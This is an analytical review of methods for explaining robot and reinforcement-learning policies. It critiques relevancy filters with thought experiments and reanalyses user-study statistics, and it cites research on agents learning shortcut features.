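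A single variable is often not enough to explain an action. In *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies*, Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki (2019) instead leave out the dimensions of the state that do not change the action and describe the rest. In the example, the robot would mention its battery but not the package or the aisle.

Changing variables one at a time can miss the real reasons for an action. Suppose a robot stops whenever a person is nearby or the robot is at its bench, and both are now true. Changing either fact alone doesn't change what the robot does, so both look irrelevant. Changing them together shows that they matter, but the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of variables.

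### Facts that guarantee the same actions

Another approach looks for facts that guarantee the action whatever the values of the other variables. For the stopped robot, either "a person is near" or "I am at the bench" is enough on its own. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, by Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, extends this idea from one action to a sequence. An explanation is then a partial description of the starting state that guarantees the policy would choose the same sequence from every state that fits it. The explanation is minimal if removing any fact would break this guarantee.

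Their example is a traveller, Yvette, who has to use a toll road but has neither cash nor a pass. Her policy is to drive to a cash machine, and then to withdraw cash if it is sunny or buy a pass online if it is raining. Today is a sunny Friday. The algorithm starts with a full description of the state and tries to delete one fact at a time:

1. It deletes "Friday". The policy would choose the same actions on any other day, so the fact stays out.
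2. It deletes "sunny". Yvette would still drive to the cash machine, but if it rained she would then buy a pass instead of withdrawing cash. The algorithm puts the fact back.
3. It tries the remaining facts in the same way and keeps those that affect the plan, such as "no cash" and "no pass".

The explanation therefore includes the weather, even though paying a toll doesn't depend on it. An engineer listing the relevant features would probably have left the weather out. Selvey and colleagues treat such a surprise as a reason to question the policy.

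This guarantee covers every state that fits the description, including states that never occurred in a run, but establishing it takes a lot of computation. For each deletion, a solver must search for values of the deleted variables that would make the neural network choose differently. The number of these checks is at most proportional to the number of actions times the number of variables. A task in which a robot carries balls between two rooms took up to 1,442 solver calls. The experiments used small problems, including a sliding puzzle with three tiles, and allowed three or four hours for each. The method also needs a model of how each action changes the state.

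### The fewest terms that show an action is best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by its expected consequences. They write the expected return as a sum of terms λᵢrᵢ, one for each rewarded outcome, where rᵢ is the reward and λᵢ is the expected number of times the outcome occurs, discounted if later rewards count for less. A minimal sufficient explanation contains the fewest terms needed to prove that the action is best.

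To find it, the program sorts the terms by how much each one contributes to the proof. It then includes the first k terms, choosing the smallest k for which

Σ(i ≤ k) λᵢrᵢ + Σ(i > k) λᵢr̄ᵢ > Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Here r̄ᵢ is the lowest possible reward for that part of the reward function, so the proof uses the worst case for every omitted term. Q(s, a′) is the expected return from taking a′ now and following the best policy afterwards.

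Suppose a rescue robot goes to the victim first. The expected contributions are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the rescue, 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the fire and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the obstacle, and the lowest possible rewards are zero. If the best alternative is worth 8, the rescue term alone is enough. If it is worth 10, the explanation also needs the fire term, which raises the sum to 11. Explanations therefore tend to be longer when the decision is close.

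Khan and colleagues tested the method on a system that recommends university courses and another that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The course explanations needed one of the four possible terms in 134 states and two in 48. The handwashing explanations needed two to six of 19 possible terms. Once the best policy was available, each explanation took about one second for courses and four for handwashing, although the course problem had 117.4 million states. The number of terms depends on the reward function, which was simple in both cases.

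A sufficient explanation exists only for an optimal action, because no set of terms can satisfy the inequality for any other action. Learned policies often choose actions that are not optimal. The lack of a sufficient explanation would show that such an action is a mistake, but not why the policy chose it. Yvette's explanation also could not mention the weather unless the reward depended on it.

The method needs no extra work from the system's designer, but users may want the knowledge a designer could add. In a study with 37 students, 65% found explanations from human course advisers easier to understand than the method's. Khan and colleagues concluded that domain-specific information makes explanations more acceptable, although it takes more effort to provide.

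### Comparing the policy with random behaviour

Recent work also measures relevance over whole runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) describes a policy by something it eventually achieves and something it always maintains. For a navigation robot, the paper's program, TLNet, most often produced "eventually reaches the goal, and never hits the chaser". People supply the predicates, and TLNet chooses among them by comparing 500 runs of the trained policy with 500 runs of a robot that moves at random.

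TLNet first removes predicates that behave similarly in both sets of runs. For each set, it calculates the shares of runs in which a predicate is always, sometimes and never true, and combines these three numbers into a vector. It removes the predicate if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is at least 0.99 (identical vectors have a similarity of 1). The table shows three invented cases.

| Predicate | Trained policy: always / sometimes / never | Random robot: always / sometimes / never | Similarity | Result |
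|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.16 | Kept |
| Near a hazard | 0 / 0.60 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.995 | Removed |
| The lamp is on | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 1 | Removed |

A neural network then learns a weight for each remaining predicate in each clause, so that the resulting formula separates the two sets of runs. Two penalties discourage repeating a predicate, either across the "eventually" and "always" parts or across clauses within a part. After training, TLNet deletes any zero weights and the smallest remaining weight, then trains again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds (20 to 34 in the experiments), or earlier if either part has only one weight left.

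Both kinds of removal made the explanations shorter. In one version of a capture-the-flag game, leaving out the first filter lowered a conciseness score from 0.41 to 0.29 without reducing accuracy. Leaving out the pruning lowered the score to 0.15 and accuracy from 95% to 78%. Yuasa and colleagues also planted irrelevant predicates, such as whether a hazard was near a movable vase. The three they name are absent from the most frequent explanations of both TLNet and the competing methods, so this test doesn't show an advantage for TLNet.

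The choice of comparison runs can hide important behaviour. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block, TLNet missed the rule that the gripper must not touch an obstacle, probably because such contact was rare in the data. If a robot acting at random also rarely touches the obstacle, avoiding it doesn't distinguish the trained policy.

The filter can even remove a feature that determines every action. Suppose the lamp in the table is on throughout half the runs and off throughout the rest, and the trained robot takes the left aisle when the lamp is on and the right aisle when it is off. The lamp behaves identically in both sets of runs, so TLNet removes it.

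*On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, avoids this comparison by training a new policy for each candidate explanation and comparing its action probabilities with the original's. This uses more information about the original policy, but training for every candidate takes much more computation than TLNet, which averages two to three minutes per explanation.

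*Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues, 2026) adapts attribution methods, which give each input a numerical importance score, to sequences of decisions. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues) uses causal models to explain an agent's behaviour. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) instead makes the policy itself easier to read by training a network that a program can prune and translate into logical rules.

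### Saying which states are impossible

Domain knowledge can also shorten an explanation without anyone deciding which features matter. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) do this for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, by using statements about which combinations of features can occur. A deterministic policy can be treated as a classifier for a single action, because it sorts states into those where it takes the action and those where it doesn't.

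Suppose a rescue robot records whether it has detected the victim and whether it has rescued the victim, and both facts stay true once they become true. The robot cannot rescue a victim it hasn't detected, so "rescued" implies "detected". Its network still produces an action for the impossible case where the victim is rescued but not detected.

| Detected | Rescued | Possible? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
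| No | No | Yes | Search |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rescue the victim |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Return to base |
| No | Yes | No | Search |

If all four rows are treated as possible, the shortest reason for returning to base is "the victim has been detected and rescued". "Rescued" alone is not enough, because it also fits the last row, where the robot searches. Once the program excludes the last row as impossible, "the victim has been rescued" is enough.

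Gorji and Rubin treat impossible combinations as don't-cares, as in circuit minimisation. They prove that every reason found without the constraint contains a reason that is sufficient with it, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest reason longer. The 2023 method by Boggess and colleagues treats unseen states as non-targets. Treating the impossible row the same way would keep "detected" in the answer.

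A short reason can still be hard to follow if the reader has to work out the constraint's consequences. Without constraints, Gorji and Rubin found eight reasons for X's win in one finished game of noughts and crosses. When they added the rules that X moves first and the players alternate, they found 46. One is that three particular squares are empty and O is in a particular corner. The empty squares block every line through that corner, and O has too few other marks to make a line elsewhere, so X must have won. This reason is correct, but most people would rather hear that X has three in a row.

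Constraints can make "why not" answers longer. Suppose the network returns to base whenever "rescued" is true, even in the impossible row, and the robot is still searching. Without the constraint, the smallest change that would make it return is to set "rescued" to true and leave "detected" false. That combination can't happen, so a valid answer has to change both facts. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that constraints can shorten "why" explanations but can only lengthen "why not" explanations. For one type of classifier trained on census data, the smallest "why" explanation shrank on average from 7.46 features to 3.65, while the smallest "why not" explanation grew from 1.00 to 1.60.

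People can write the constraints, or a program can learn them from data. Yu and colleagues collect rules that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". These rules averaged more than 99% accuracy on new data, but there were nearly 2,000 per dataset. If 2,000 rules each failed in 1% of new cases, the average new case would break 20 of them. An explanation that relies on a broken rule may be wrong, so the program also reports which rules it used so that a person can check them.

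Even a correct constraint doesn't identify the cause of an action. Gorji and Rubin treat reasons that cover the same possible states as equivalent and pick one arbitrarily. If a bench lamp is on exactly when a robot is at the bench, an explanation could still give the lamp as the robot's reason for stopping.

### Who supplies what, and what happens to an unnecessary feature

The approaches differ most over a feature like Yvette's weather, which the policy uses but the task does not need.

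| Approach | What people supply | Main cost | What happens to the unnecessary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy filter | Predicates, and what is relevant to each action | The engineer's time, then minimising a formula | It disappears if the engineer considers it irrelevant |
| Most relevant variable (Elizalde and colleagues) | Named variables and a model of the task | Solving the model, then one comparison for each alternative value | The policy rule may select it, but only one variable appears |
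| Leaving out dimensions that don't change the action (Struckmeier and colleagues) | Named dimensions of the state | Checking the policy in other states | It stays if changing it changes the action |
| Facts that guarantee the actions (Selvey and colleagues) | Named variables and a model of each action's effects | Many slow solver calls | It stays if the guarantee depends on it |
| Minimal sufficient explanation (Khan and colleagues) | Rewards and a model of the task | Calculating how often each outcome will occur | It doesn't appear unless the reward depends on it |
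| Temporal logic with pruning (Yuasa and colleagues) | Predicates | 1,000 runs and a few minutes of training | It may disappear if it behaves the same in random runs |
| Constraints on possible states (Gorji and Rubin) | True statements about the task | A logical search through the classifier's decisions | It stays unless the constraints make it redundant |

A true constraint cannot remove the weather from Yvette's explanation, because both sunny and rainy days are possible. Selvey and colleagues did not use constraints, but expect that they could greatly simplify explanations of policies. With constraints, however, their fast algorithm for sequences might keep some unnecessary facts.

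All of these approaches still depend on people for the vocabulary. Measuring relevance can show that a variable matters, but not what it means to an operator. Elizalde and colleagues therefore planned to find the most relevant variable from the model and then use it to look up an expert's knowledge about the plant.

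## What a filtered explanation can leave out or get wrong

A relevancy filter removes features before anyone has checked whether the policy uses them. For this to be harmless, something like the following argument has to hold:

1. Users need only the information that bears on their question.
2. The structure of the task determines what bears on the question.
3. The policy follows the structure of the task.
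4. So a filter based on the task's structure removes nothing that users need.

Boggess and colleagues do not state this argument explicitly. They call the removed features irrelevant. They claim soundness for the policy abstraction and the summary chart, but not for the filtered answers.

A feature can bear on a rescue because the task depends on it or because this particular policy's decision depends on it. The claim about users' needs is plausible in the second sense, since someone who asks when the UAV rescues the victim wants to know what this UAV does. But an engineer's list contains features that are relevant in the first sense, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has to connect the two.

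What users need from an explanation also depends on their purpose. Boggess and colleagues want explanations to support collaboration with the robots and to help users "debug faulty agent behavior". A co-worker planning a shift can ignore a feature that should not affect a rescue, but that feature may be the most useful thing an explanation could mention to someone looking for a fault.

The second premise can fail in practice because engineers may leave out part of the structure, such as the obstacle that blocks the way to the fire. The 2025 method by Boggess and colleagues reduces this problem by keeping possible prerequisites.

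But even a complete list of the task's rules would not tell us what a policy responds to, because many different policies can follow the same rules. The rescue team can save the victim first or last. It could also make the rescue wait for something the rules never mention, and still complete the mission. The third premise therefore has to mean that the policy's decision about a task depends only on what the task requires, which is a stronger condition than obeying the rules.

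### Thought experiment 1: a rescue that waits for the fire

Suppose the trained team rescues the victim only once the fire is out. We can express this with a new predicate, "the fire is out", which stays true after the robots extinguish the fire, unlike "completes the fire". If a user asks when the UAV rescues the victim, the filter again keeps only the two victim predicates for each robot.

The graph could have ten states in which the UAV and UGV1 detect the victim and UGV2 does not, and which differ only in dropped features.

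| The fire | Number of states | Kept code (UAV, UGV1, UGV2 detect the victim) | What the UAV and UGV1 do | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 6 | 110 | Rescue the victim | Target |
| Burning | 4 | 110 | Wait | Non-target |

The code 110 is now on both lists, so no exact rule exists. The published pseudocode passes the two lists to the minimiser without checking for this, so the result depends on how the minimiser treats 110. If it treats 110 as a target, the answer is wrong about the four states where the fire is burning. If it treats 110 as a non-target, the answer misses six rescues. An error message would be better than either, because the user would know something was wrong.

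A better minimiser would not help, because any rule that uses only the kept features must treat all ten states alike and so gets at least four of them wrong.

A user who then sees two robots waiting beside the victim might ask why they don't rescue it. The filtered method can't explain this, because this state has the same code as states in which the robots do rescue the victim. With the full vocabulary, the explanation is that the fire is not out.

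### When dropping features loses nothing

The ten states suggest a general test. Let k(s) be the kept code of an observed state s, and let t(s) be 1 if s is a target and 0 if it is not. A rule that uses only the kept features and is right about every observed state exists exactly when

k(s) = k(s′) implies t(s) = t(s′), for all observed states s and s′.

A rule over the kept features can classify every state correctly if and only if those features determine whether a state is a target. The condition is necessary because if two states have the same kept code but different labels, every rule over the kept features classifies them the same way and gets one wrong. It is sufficient because we can write out each target code in full and join the results with "or". The resulting formula is true of every target and, since no non-target has the same code as a target, false of every non-target. It may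 be very long, but the minimiser can shorten it.

For a "when" question, the condition always holds before filtering, because every state in the graph has its own full code and one label. Any overlap after filtering therefore comes from the dropped features.

A program can check the condition in one pass through the states:

```
for each observed state s:
    c = the kept code of s
    if s is a target, add 1 to targets[c]
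    otherwise, add 1 to nontargets[c]
    if targets[c] and nontargets[c] are both above 0, mark c as a clash
```

The filtered algorithm already computes each state's code and label, so the check adds little more than a lookup per state. When states with the same code have different labels, even the best rule must mislabel the group with the less common label, which has four states for the code 110. Counting visits instead of states would show how often a user would encounter these mistakes.

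The check can miss a difference in how likely an action is in two states, because a state counts as a target if the action ever occurs there. Suppose the team rescues the victim on 49 of 50 visits when the fire is out and on 1 of 50 when it is burning. Both states are targets, so the check detects no clash, even though a rescue is much more likely when the fire is out.

A measure from Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, can be adapted to this case. They wanted to know whether trained agents use their memory, so they measured how much an agent's history helps to predict its action once its current observation is known. Replacing the history with a dropped feature D and the observation with the kept features K gives

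I(D; A | K) / H(A | K).

H(A | K) is the uncertainty about the action A that remains once the kept features K are known, and I(D; A | K) is the part of this uncertainty that the dropped feature D removes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0 if D adds nothing and 1 if it fully determines the action. In the example with 50 visits of each kind, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and knowing about the fire removes 0.86 of it, so a filter that dropped the fire would leave out most of what determines whether a rescue happens.

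The measure works best on one feature at a time and with many visits to each state. If every state appears only once in the data and has a unique combination of dropped features, those features together will seem to explain everything.

### Thought experiment 2: a robot that mostly waits

The filter also drops actions, and the condition on features doesn't cover this. Suppose the UAV detects the victim in ten states, and it waits in seven and rescues the victim in three. A user asks what the UAV does when it detects the victim, and the engineer has listed "rescue" as the only action relevant to detecting the victim.

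Because the filter discards irrelevant actions before counting, it drops the seven waits and counts only the three rescues. The resulting answer is that the UAV is "most likely to rescue the victim", although it does so in only 30% of the states. The answer would be the same if the UAV rescued the victim in one state out of a thousand, so when only one action is relevant, the answer shows only that the action sometimes occurs.

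The program could avoid the error by counting the actions before filtering them. It could then report that the UAV waits in seven of the ten states and rescues the victim in three. If it must name only one action, dropping the others is harmless only when the most frequent action overall is also relevant.

Waiting is usually uninformative, but it needs explaining when the UAV is beside a victim. The filtered answer gives the user no reason to check whether the UAV is waiting in those seven states because no ground robot has arrived, in which case the policy is fine, or because the UAV has a fault.

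*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses the video game Kangaroo as a test. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to free her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and trained agents tended to learn to do that instead. They reached fairly high scores without completing the level. An engineer who had read only the documentation would list climbing as the relevant action. If an agent ever climbed, the filtered explanation would then be that it most likely climbs.

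### Thought experiment 3: a robot that can rescue alone

Suppose a fault in the simulator lets the UAV rescue the victim on its own, and the UAV has learned to do so. The engineer has still specified that a rescue requires both the UAV and a ground vehicle.

The filter still labels states where the UAV is alone beside the victim as non-targets, so the answer is the same as for a healthy team. A user would conclude that a rescue requires two robots, even though the recorded runs include rescues by a single robot. The baseline without the filter would label these states correctly.

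The one-pass check misses the wrong label that the engineer's false statement produced. The code 100, for the UAV alone, appears only among the non-targets, and the codes for the UAV with a partner appear only among the targets, so the kept features determine every label. The condition guarantees that a rule fits the labels, but the labels themselves need a separate check.

The graph contains the evidence needed to check the engineer's statement. A program can find the arrows on which the UAV attempts a rescue without a permitted partner, then check whether the next state satisfies "the UAV completes the victim". If this predicate is false, the attempt failed and excluding it was right. A successful attempt contradicts the engineer's statement. In the three-robot mission, the program would have to look through 577 arrows.

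Such a fault matters most when the team leaves the simulator. A real UAV with this policy would go to the victim alone, try to lift it and fail, and its supervisors would have had no warning from the explanation. The outcome check can also miss faults, since it can find only those the policy used during recording.

### Trained agents that use the wrong features

Finding out how often real policies depart from the task in ways like these requires testing them. The best-documented case is the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Most people would say that a player should watch the ball.

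Delfosse and colleagues trained a Pong agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree over named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. When they read the tree, they found that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. The opponent's paddle may even be more reliable to track, because the ball flickers on the screen.

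To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of conventional neural networks trained on the same game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, had shown the ball and both paddles, so the networks had seemed to be basing their decisions on relevant objects.

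A relevancy filter for Pong would keep the ball and drop the opponent. The resulting rule, that the agent moves up when the ball is above its paddle, would fit nearly every recorded frame. The one-pass check would probably find a few frames that contradict the rule, from moments when the opponent lagged behind the ball, and an engineer could easily dismiss them as noise.

Delfosse and colleagues also used expert knowledge as a filter, but they applied it to the agent's inputs. They removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent, which could then play with or without a visible opponent. An explanation that leaves out the opponent is then accurate, because filtering the inputs changes the policy, while filtering only the explanation does not.

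A larger study suggests that the Pong result is not unusual. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier. One alteration stops all the traffic in a road-crossing game. When people played 15 altered games, their scores rose clearly in 13. IMPALA, which held up best among the conventional deep learning methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

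Reading the decision tree first revealed the shortcut in Pong, so Blüml and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts. A fall in score also shows only that the policy depended on something that changed, not necessarily on a particular irrelevant feature. An image unlike any in training might disrupt a network more generally. Still, an explanation based on what people think the task is would have given little warning of these failures.

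Tessera and colleagues examined policies for teams of agents in 37 cooperative scenarios, including Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Designers usually describe such scenarios as requiring agents to remember past observations and coordinate using partial information. All the policies' actions depended to some extent on history, but only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high scores. A feature can therefore affect what an agent does without helping it, and an engineer who lists only what the task needs would leave that feature out.

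Agents often coordinated by matching actions at the same moment, which can come from a fixed convention, rather than by responding to what a partner had done earlier, as a designer might expect. In the rescue mission, an engineer might assume that UGV1 comes because the UAV has found the victim, when both robots are following a routine. Tessera and colleagues did not study the rescue, warehouse or foraging tasks on which Boggess and colleagues tested the filter, so it is unknown how far the policies learned for those tasks depart from them.

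### Passing the check for the wrong reason

The one-pass check covers only observed states, and training tends to make these states uninformative. Once an agent settles on a policy, it keeps taking the same routes, which creates correlations between features that have no necessary connection. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

One of the environments Suau and colleagues used is a corridor with a key near the start and a locked door at the end. The agent can't see whether it is holding the key, so it has to remember. During training it always starts at the same end and picks up the key on the way, so once it is well along the corridor it always has the key and can act on its position alone. When the researchers started agents near the door without the key, those trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from the current policy's own runs,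 did worse as training went on. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, performed well in both the original and this modified version.

An engineer would list the key as relevant to going to the door. A filter might then produce the rule "the agent goes to the door when it has the key". In the recorded runs, the agent always has the key when it is far along the corridor, so the runs don't contradict the rule. But the rule is wrong about an agent that starts near the door without the key.

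Suau and colleagues prove that the features that are enough to predict rewards and next states while an agent follows its policy can be fewer than the task needs in general, as with the key. They also prove that these features can include some that are superfluous to the task. An engineer's list can therefore keep features the policy ignores and drop features it uses.

Their experiments use tiny grid worlds, and they leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. But they point to earlier work in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far they had got. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding.

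The fire can disappear from the rescue data in the same way. If the team always puts out the fire before any robot reaches the victim, the four states with a burning fire never occur. The code 110 then belongs only to targets and the check passes, although the policy would still wait if the fire were burning. To find this out, someone has to create the missing situation, for example with a test run that starts with two robots beside the victim and the fire burning.

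*How do I fool you?* covers the same weakness in explanations of classifiers. In it, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can agree with a model in every case and still mislead people about it, because the features it mentions can stand in for the ones it omits. They also tested the effect on trust with 41 law students. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. It used race and gender, the two features the students had most wanted it to ignore, and left out the two they had most wanted included, previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. Each student saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

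| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two preferred features | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| An explanation with the two preferred features but not race or gender | 88% |

The three explanations were about equally accurate, matching the model's predictions in 97.3% to 98.9% of cases. The groups had only about ten students each, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. The researchers had also told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

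Lakkaraju and Bastani left out race and gender on purpose, to see whether they could mislead people. An engineer who builds a relevancy filter doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but follows a similar procedure, leaving out what an expert thinks should not matter. The result also counts against the premise that users need only information relevant to the task, because these students most needed to know that the model used features they considered out of place.

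### Making the filter safer

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to run the overlap check before every minimisation. If the check finds a clash, the program can find the dropped feature responsible by restoring one feature at a time and repeating the check. In the three-robot mission, a question about the rescue has 12 dropped digits, or 13 if "the fire is out" is also dropped. Checking all 13 over 63 states takes 819 lookups, which is trivial compared with the minimisation. In the first thought experiment, restoring "the fire is out" reduces the number of unavoidable mistakes from four to zero.

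The answer can then name the feature: "The UAV rescues the victim when it and a ground robot detect the victim and the fire is out. The fire is not on the list of features relevant to a rescue." From the second sentence, the engineer can see that either the list or the policy needs correcting. Sometimes no single feature removes the clash, so the program has to try pairs or larger groups, whose number grows quickly.

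A restored feature may also separate the same states only by coincidence. A test run could help settle this by changing the feature and checking whether the action changes, as in the methods that measure relevance from the policy. Until then, the answer could use "may", but the 2025 method by Boggess and colleagues reserves that word for tasks whose order is unknown, so users would need to be able to tell whether the doubt is about the feature or the order.

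Another safeguard is to let users see the full answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model. The students could ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the result for students who saw the model itself. But the sample was very small, and the students had an obvious question to ask. A user who doesn't know that the fire affects the rescue is less likely to request an answer that includes it, so the program should offer the full answer whenever a check finds a problem.

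For larger teams, a program may be unable to give the full explanation, because minimisation without the filter can run out of time. It could instead show a few pairs of states that match on every feature the filter keeps but have different labels, and list the dropped features that differ. This needs no minimisation, and a pair such as "fire out, robots rescue" and "fire burning, robots wait" is easy to read.

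How much to filter should depend on what the user is doing. Someone coordinating work with robots that have already passed testing needs a quick answer, so a short rule that is right in nearly all the situations they will meet is usually better. Someone looking for faults should start with as little filtering as the computation allows, because the engineer's description of how the robots cooperate is also being tested. Filtering with that description can hide a fault, as happened with the UAV that rescued alone.

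Testers also need a way to choose which states to examine without assuming that the robots cooperate as intended. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as a failure caused by agents making incompatible choices, even though each does what it estimates to be best. To find likely cases, they compare the agents' estimates of future reward. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total from the same situation. If one estimates 100 and another 20, at least one is wrong about what the team will do.

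For each possible starting state, their method takes each agent's estimate for its best action and adds up the differences between every pair of estimates. It runs a test only if the sum exceeds a threshold, which they usually set so that about a tenth of starting states qualify. Computing the sum doesn't require running the mission.

In one environment, a "speaker" knows the goal and has to guide a "listener" to it. With agents trained separately, 25,000 random tests produced 1,250 failures, or 5%. Combining the method with a genetic algorithm, which searches for difficult starting positions, produced 1,008 failures in 4,444 tests, or about 23%. "Failure" means a reward in roughly the lowest 5% of the random tests, so some failures may have been mistakes by a single agent. But the method made no significant difference in a coin-collecting game with separately trained agents, probably because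 the starting state had little influence on the outcome.

A tester could take the starting states that this method selects and ask unfiltered "why not" questions about what goes wrong in them. The policies in the 2022 experiments present some obstacles. Boggess and colleagues trained them with an actor-critic method, while the method from Gross and colleagues requires agents that estimate a value for each of their own actions. In level-based foraging, agents can also earn different rewards, so their estimates should differ even when they coordinate perfectly. A UAV that rescues victims alone would also earn its usual reward, so a search for low rewards would miss it. Finding that fault still requires comparing the engineer's statement with what the robots did.

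## What user studies show about length and completeness

One argument for a relevancy filter is that people do better with a short, relevant answer than with a long one. Boggess and colleagues ran user studies for all three of their papers. They recruited participants through university mailing lists and paid bonuses for correct answers. Each participant used both the new explanations and a baseline, and half started with the baseline. Participants rated both on seven qualities, including satisfaction, completeness and trust.

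| Study | People | New explanation | Baseline | Correct answers (new / baseline) | Ratings significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, answers | 116 | With the relevancy filter | Without it | 5.2 / 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, summaries | 116 | Chart of the most probable path | Animation of the same path | 1.8 / 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | 88 | Every failure in a requested plan | The first failure only | 3.1 / 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
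| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, summaries | 20 | One summary of the whole team | A separate graph for each robot | 4.25 / 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, answers | 21 | "Must" and "may" conditions | Merged answers for single robots | Better on all three question types | 7 of 7 |

The new explanations did better in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. But each comparison changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether the new explanations did better because they were shorter.

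### Six questions about rescue robots

In the 2022 test of the filter, each person answered six questions with each version, covering two maps and the three question types. In a published sample of a "when" question, participants read that robot III rescues the victim when it and either of the other robots detect the victim, then looked at a map and decided whether robot III rescues the victim there. In the "why not" sample, they read an explanation of a failure on one map and made a prediction about another. In the "what" sample, they chose the robot's most likely action from a list of five or answered "I don't know".

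If all the questions had the same format as these samples, four were yes-or-no questions and two had five possible actions. Someone who guessed every time would average 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 correct answers. Participants given the unfiltered explanations scored 2.3, so they seem to have done no better than guessing.

Boggess and colleagues report paired t-tests, which compare each person's two scores, but the degrees of freedom they give don't match such a test. Degrees of freedom reflect the number of independent observations, so a paired test with 116 people has 115. The paper gives 1390 for the filter and 462 for the summaries, which fit a test that treats every answer as an independent observation (116 × 12 − 2 = 1390 and 116 × 4 − 2 = 462). Applying that test to the published averages for the filter gives a t of about 21.5, close to the reported 21.1.

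Each person's answers were clearly not independent of one another. If they had been, the scores with the filter would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8, but it was 1.7. This spread would fit, for example, a group in which four out of five people answered everything correctly and the rest got only one or two answers right.

The result survives a correction. The standard deviation of the differences between people's two scores cannot exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, which is 1.7 + 1.0 = 2.7. A proper paired test would therefore give at least

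t = 2.9 / (2.7 / √116) ≈ 11.6.

The same calculation for the summaries gives at least 9.7. A value of about 2 is enough for significance, so the error affects the reported precision but not the conclusion that people scored higher.

### Shorter, or better informed?

Boggess and colleagues attribute the filter's success to answers that are succinct but still contain enough information about behaviour and cooperation. Their study can't separate the effects of these two qualities, and it is unclear whether the filtered answers were generally shorter. In the paper's examples from the rescue mission, only the "what" answer is shorter.

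All three filtered answers, however, contain information needed to answer questions like the samples. Suppose a map shows the UAV alone beside the victim and both ground robots on open ground. The unfiltered rule predicts a rescue because it omits the partner, while the filtered rule correctly predicts none. For the "what" question, participants had to choose the most likely action, but the baseline lists only the possible ones, so even someone who understood it perfectly would have had to guess.

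Testing two more versions of each answer would separate the effects of length and completeness. One would keep the cooperation facts and add true but irrelevant remarks, such as that the UAV rescues the victim whether or not it detects the obstacle. The other would be short and leave out the partner. The table shows the results to expect if only length or only completeness matters.

| Version of the answer | Score if only content matters | Score if only length matters |
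|---|---|---|
| Short, with the partner (the filtered answer) | High | High |
| Long, with the partner | High | Low |
| Short, without the partner | Low | High |
| Long, without the partner | Low | Low |

The added remarks would have to be irrelevant to both the policy and the task. The method of Struckmeier and colleagues, which leaves out parts of the state that do not change the action, could help identify such remarks. The analysis should compare people's scores, or use a statistical model that allows for several answers from the same person.

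The questions would also need to change. None of the published samples depends on a feature that the filter removes, so filtering was unlikely to mislead participants. A fairer test would include a team of robots that rescues the victim only after the fire is out, and participants would predict what the robots do while it is still burning. The filtered explanation would then lead them to the wrong prediction, however easy it was to read.

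### Charts, failed plans and separate robots

The charts and animations show the same behaviour, the most probable path. In a sample question, participants choose which of seven combinations of robots is required to remove an obstacle. The chart puts the two robots in one column under the same task, while someone watching the animation has to notice when they work together and remember it. The doubled score is therefore good evidence for presenting cooperation explicitly. It is weaker evidence for deleting information, because the chart also replaces a moving picture with a table that people can consult while answering.

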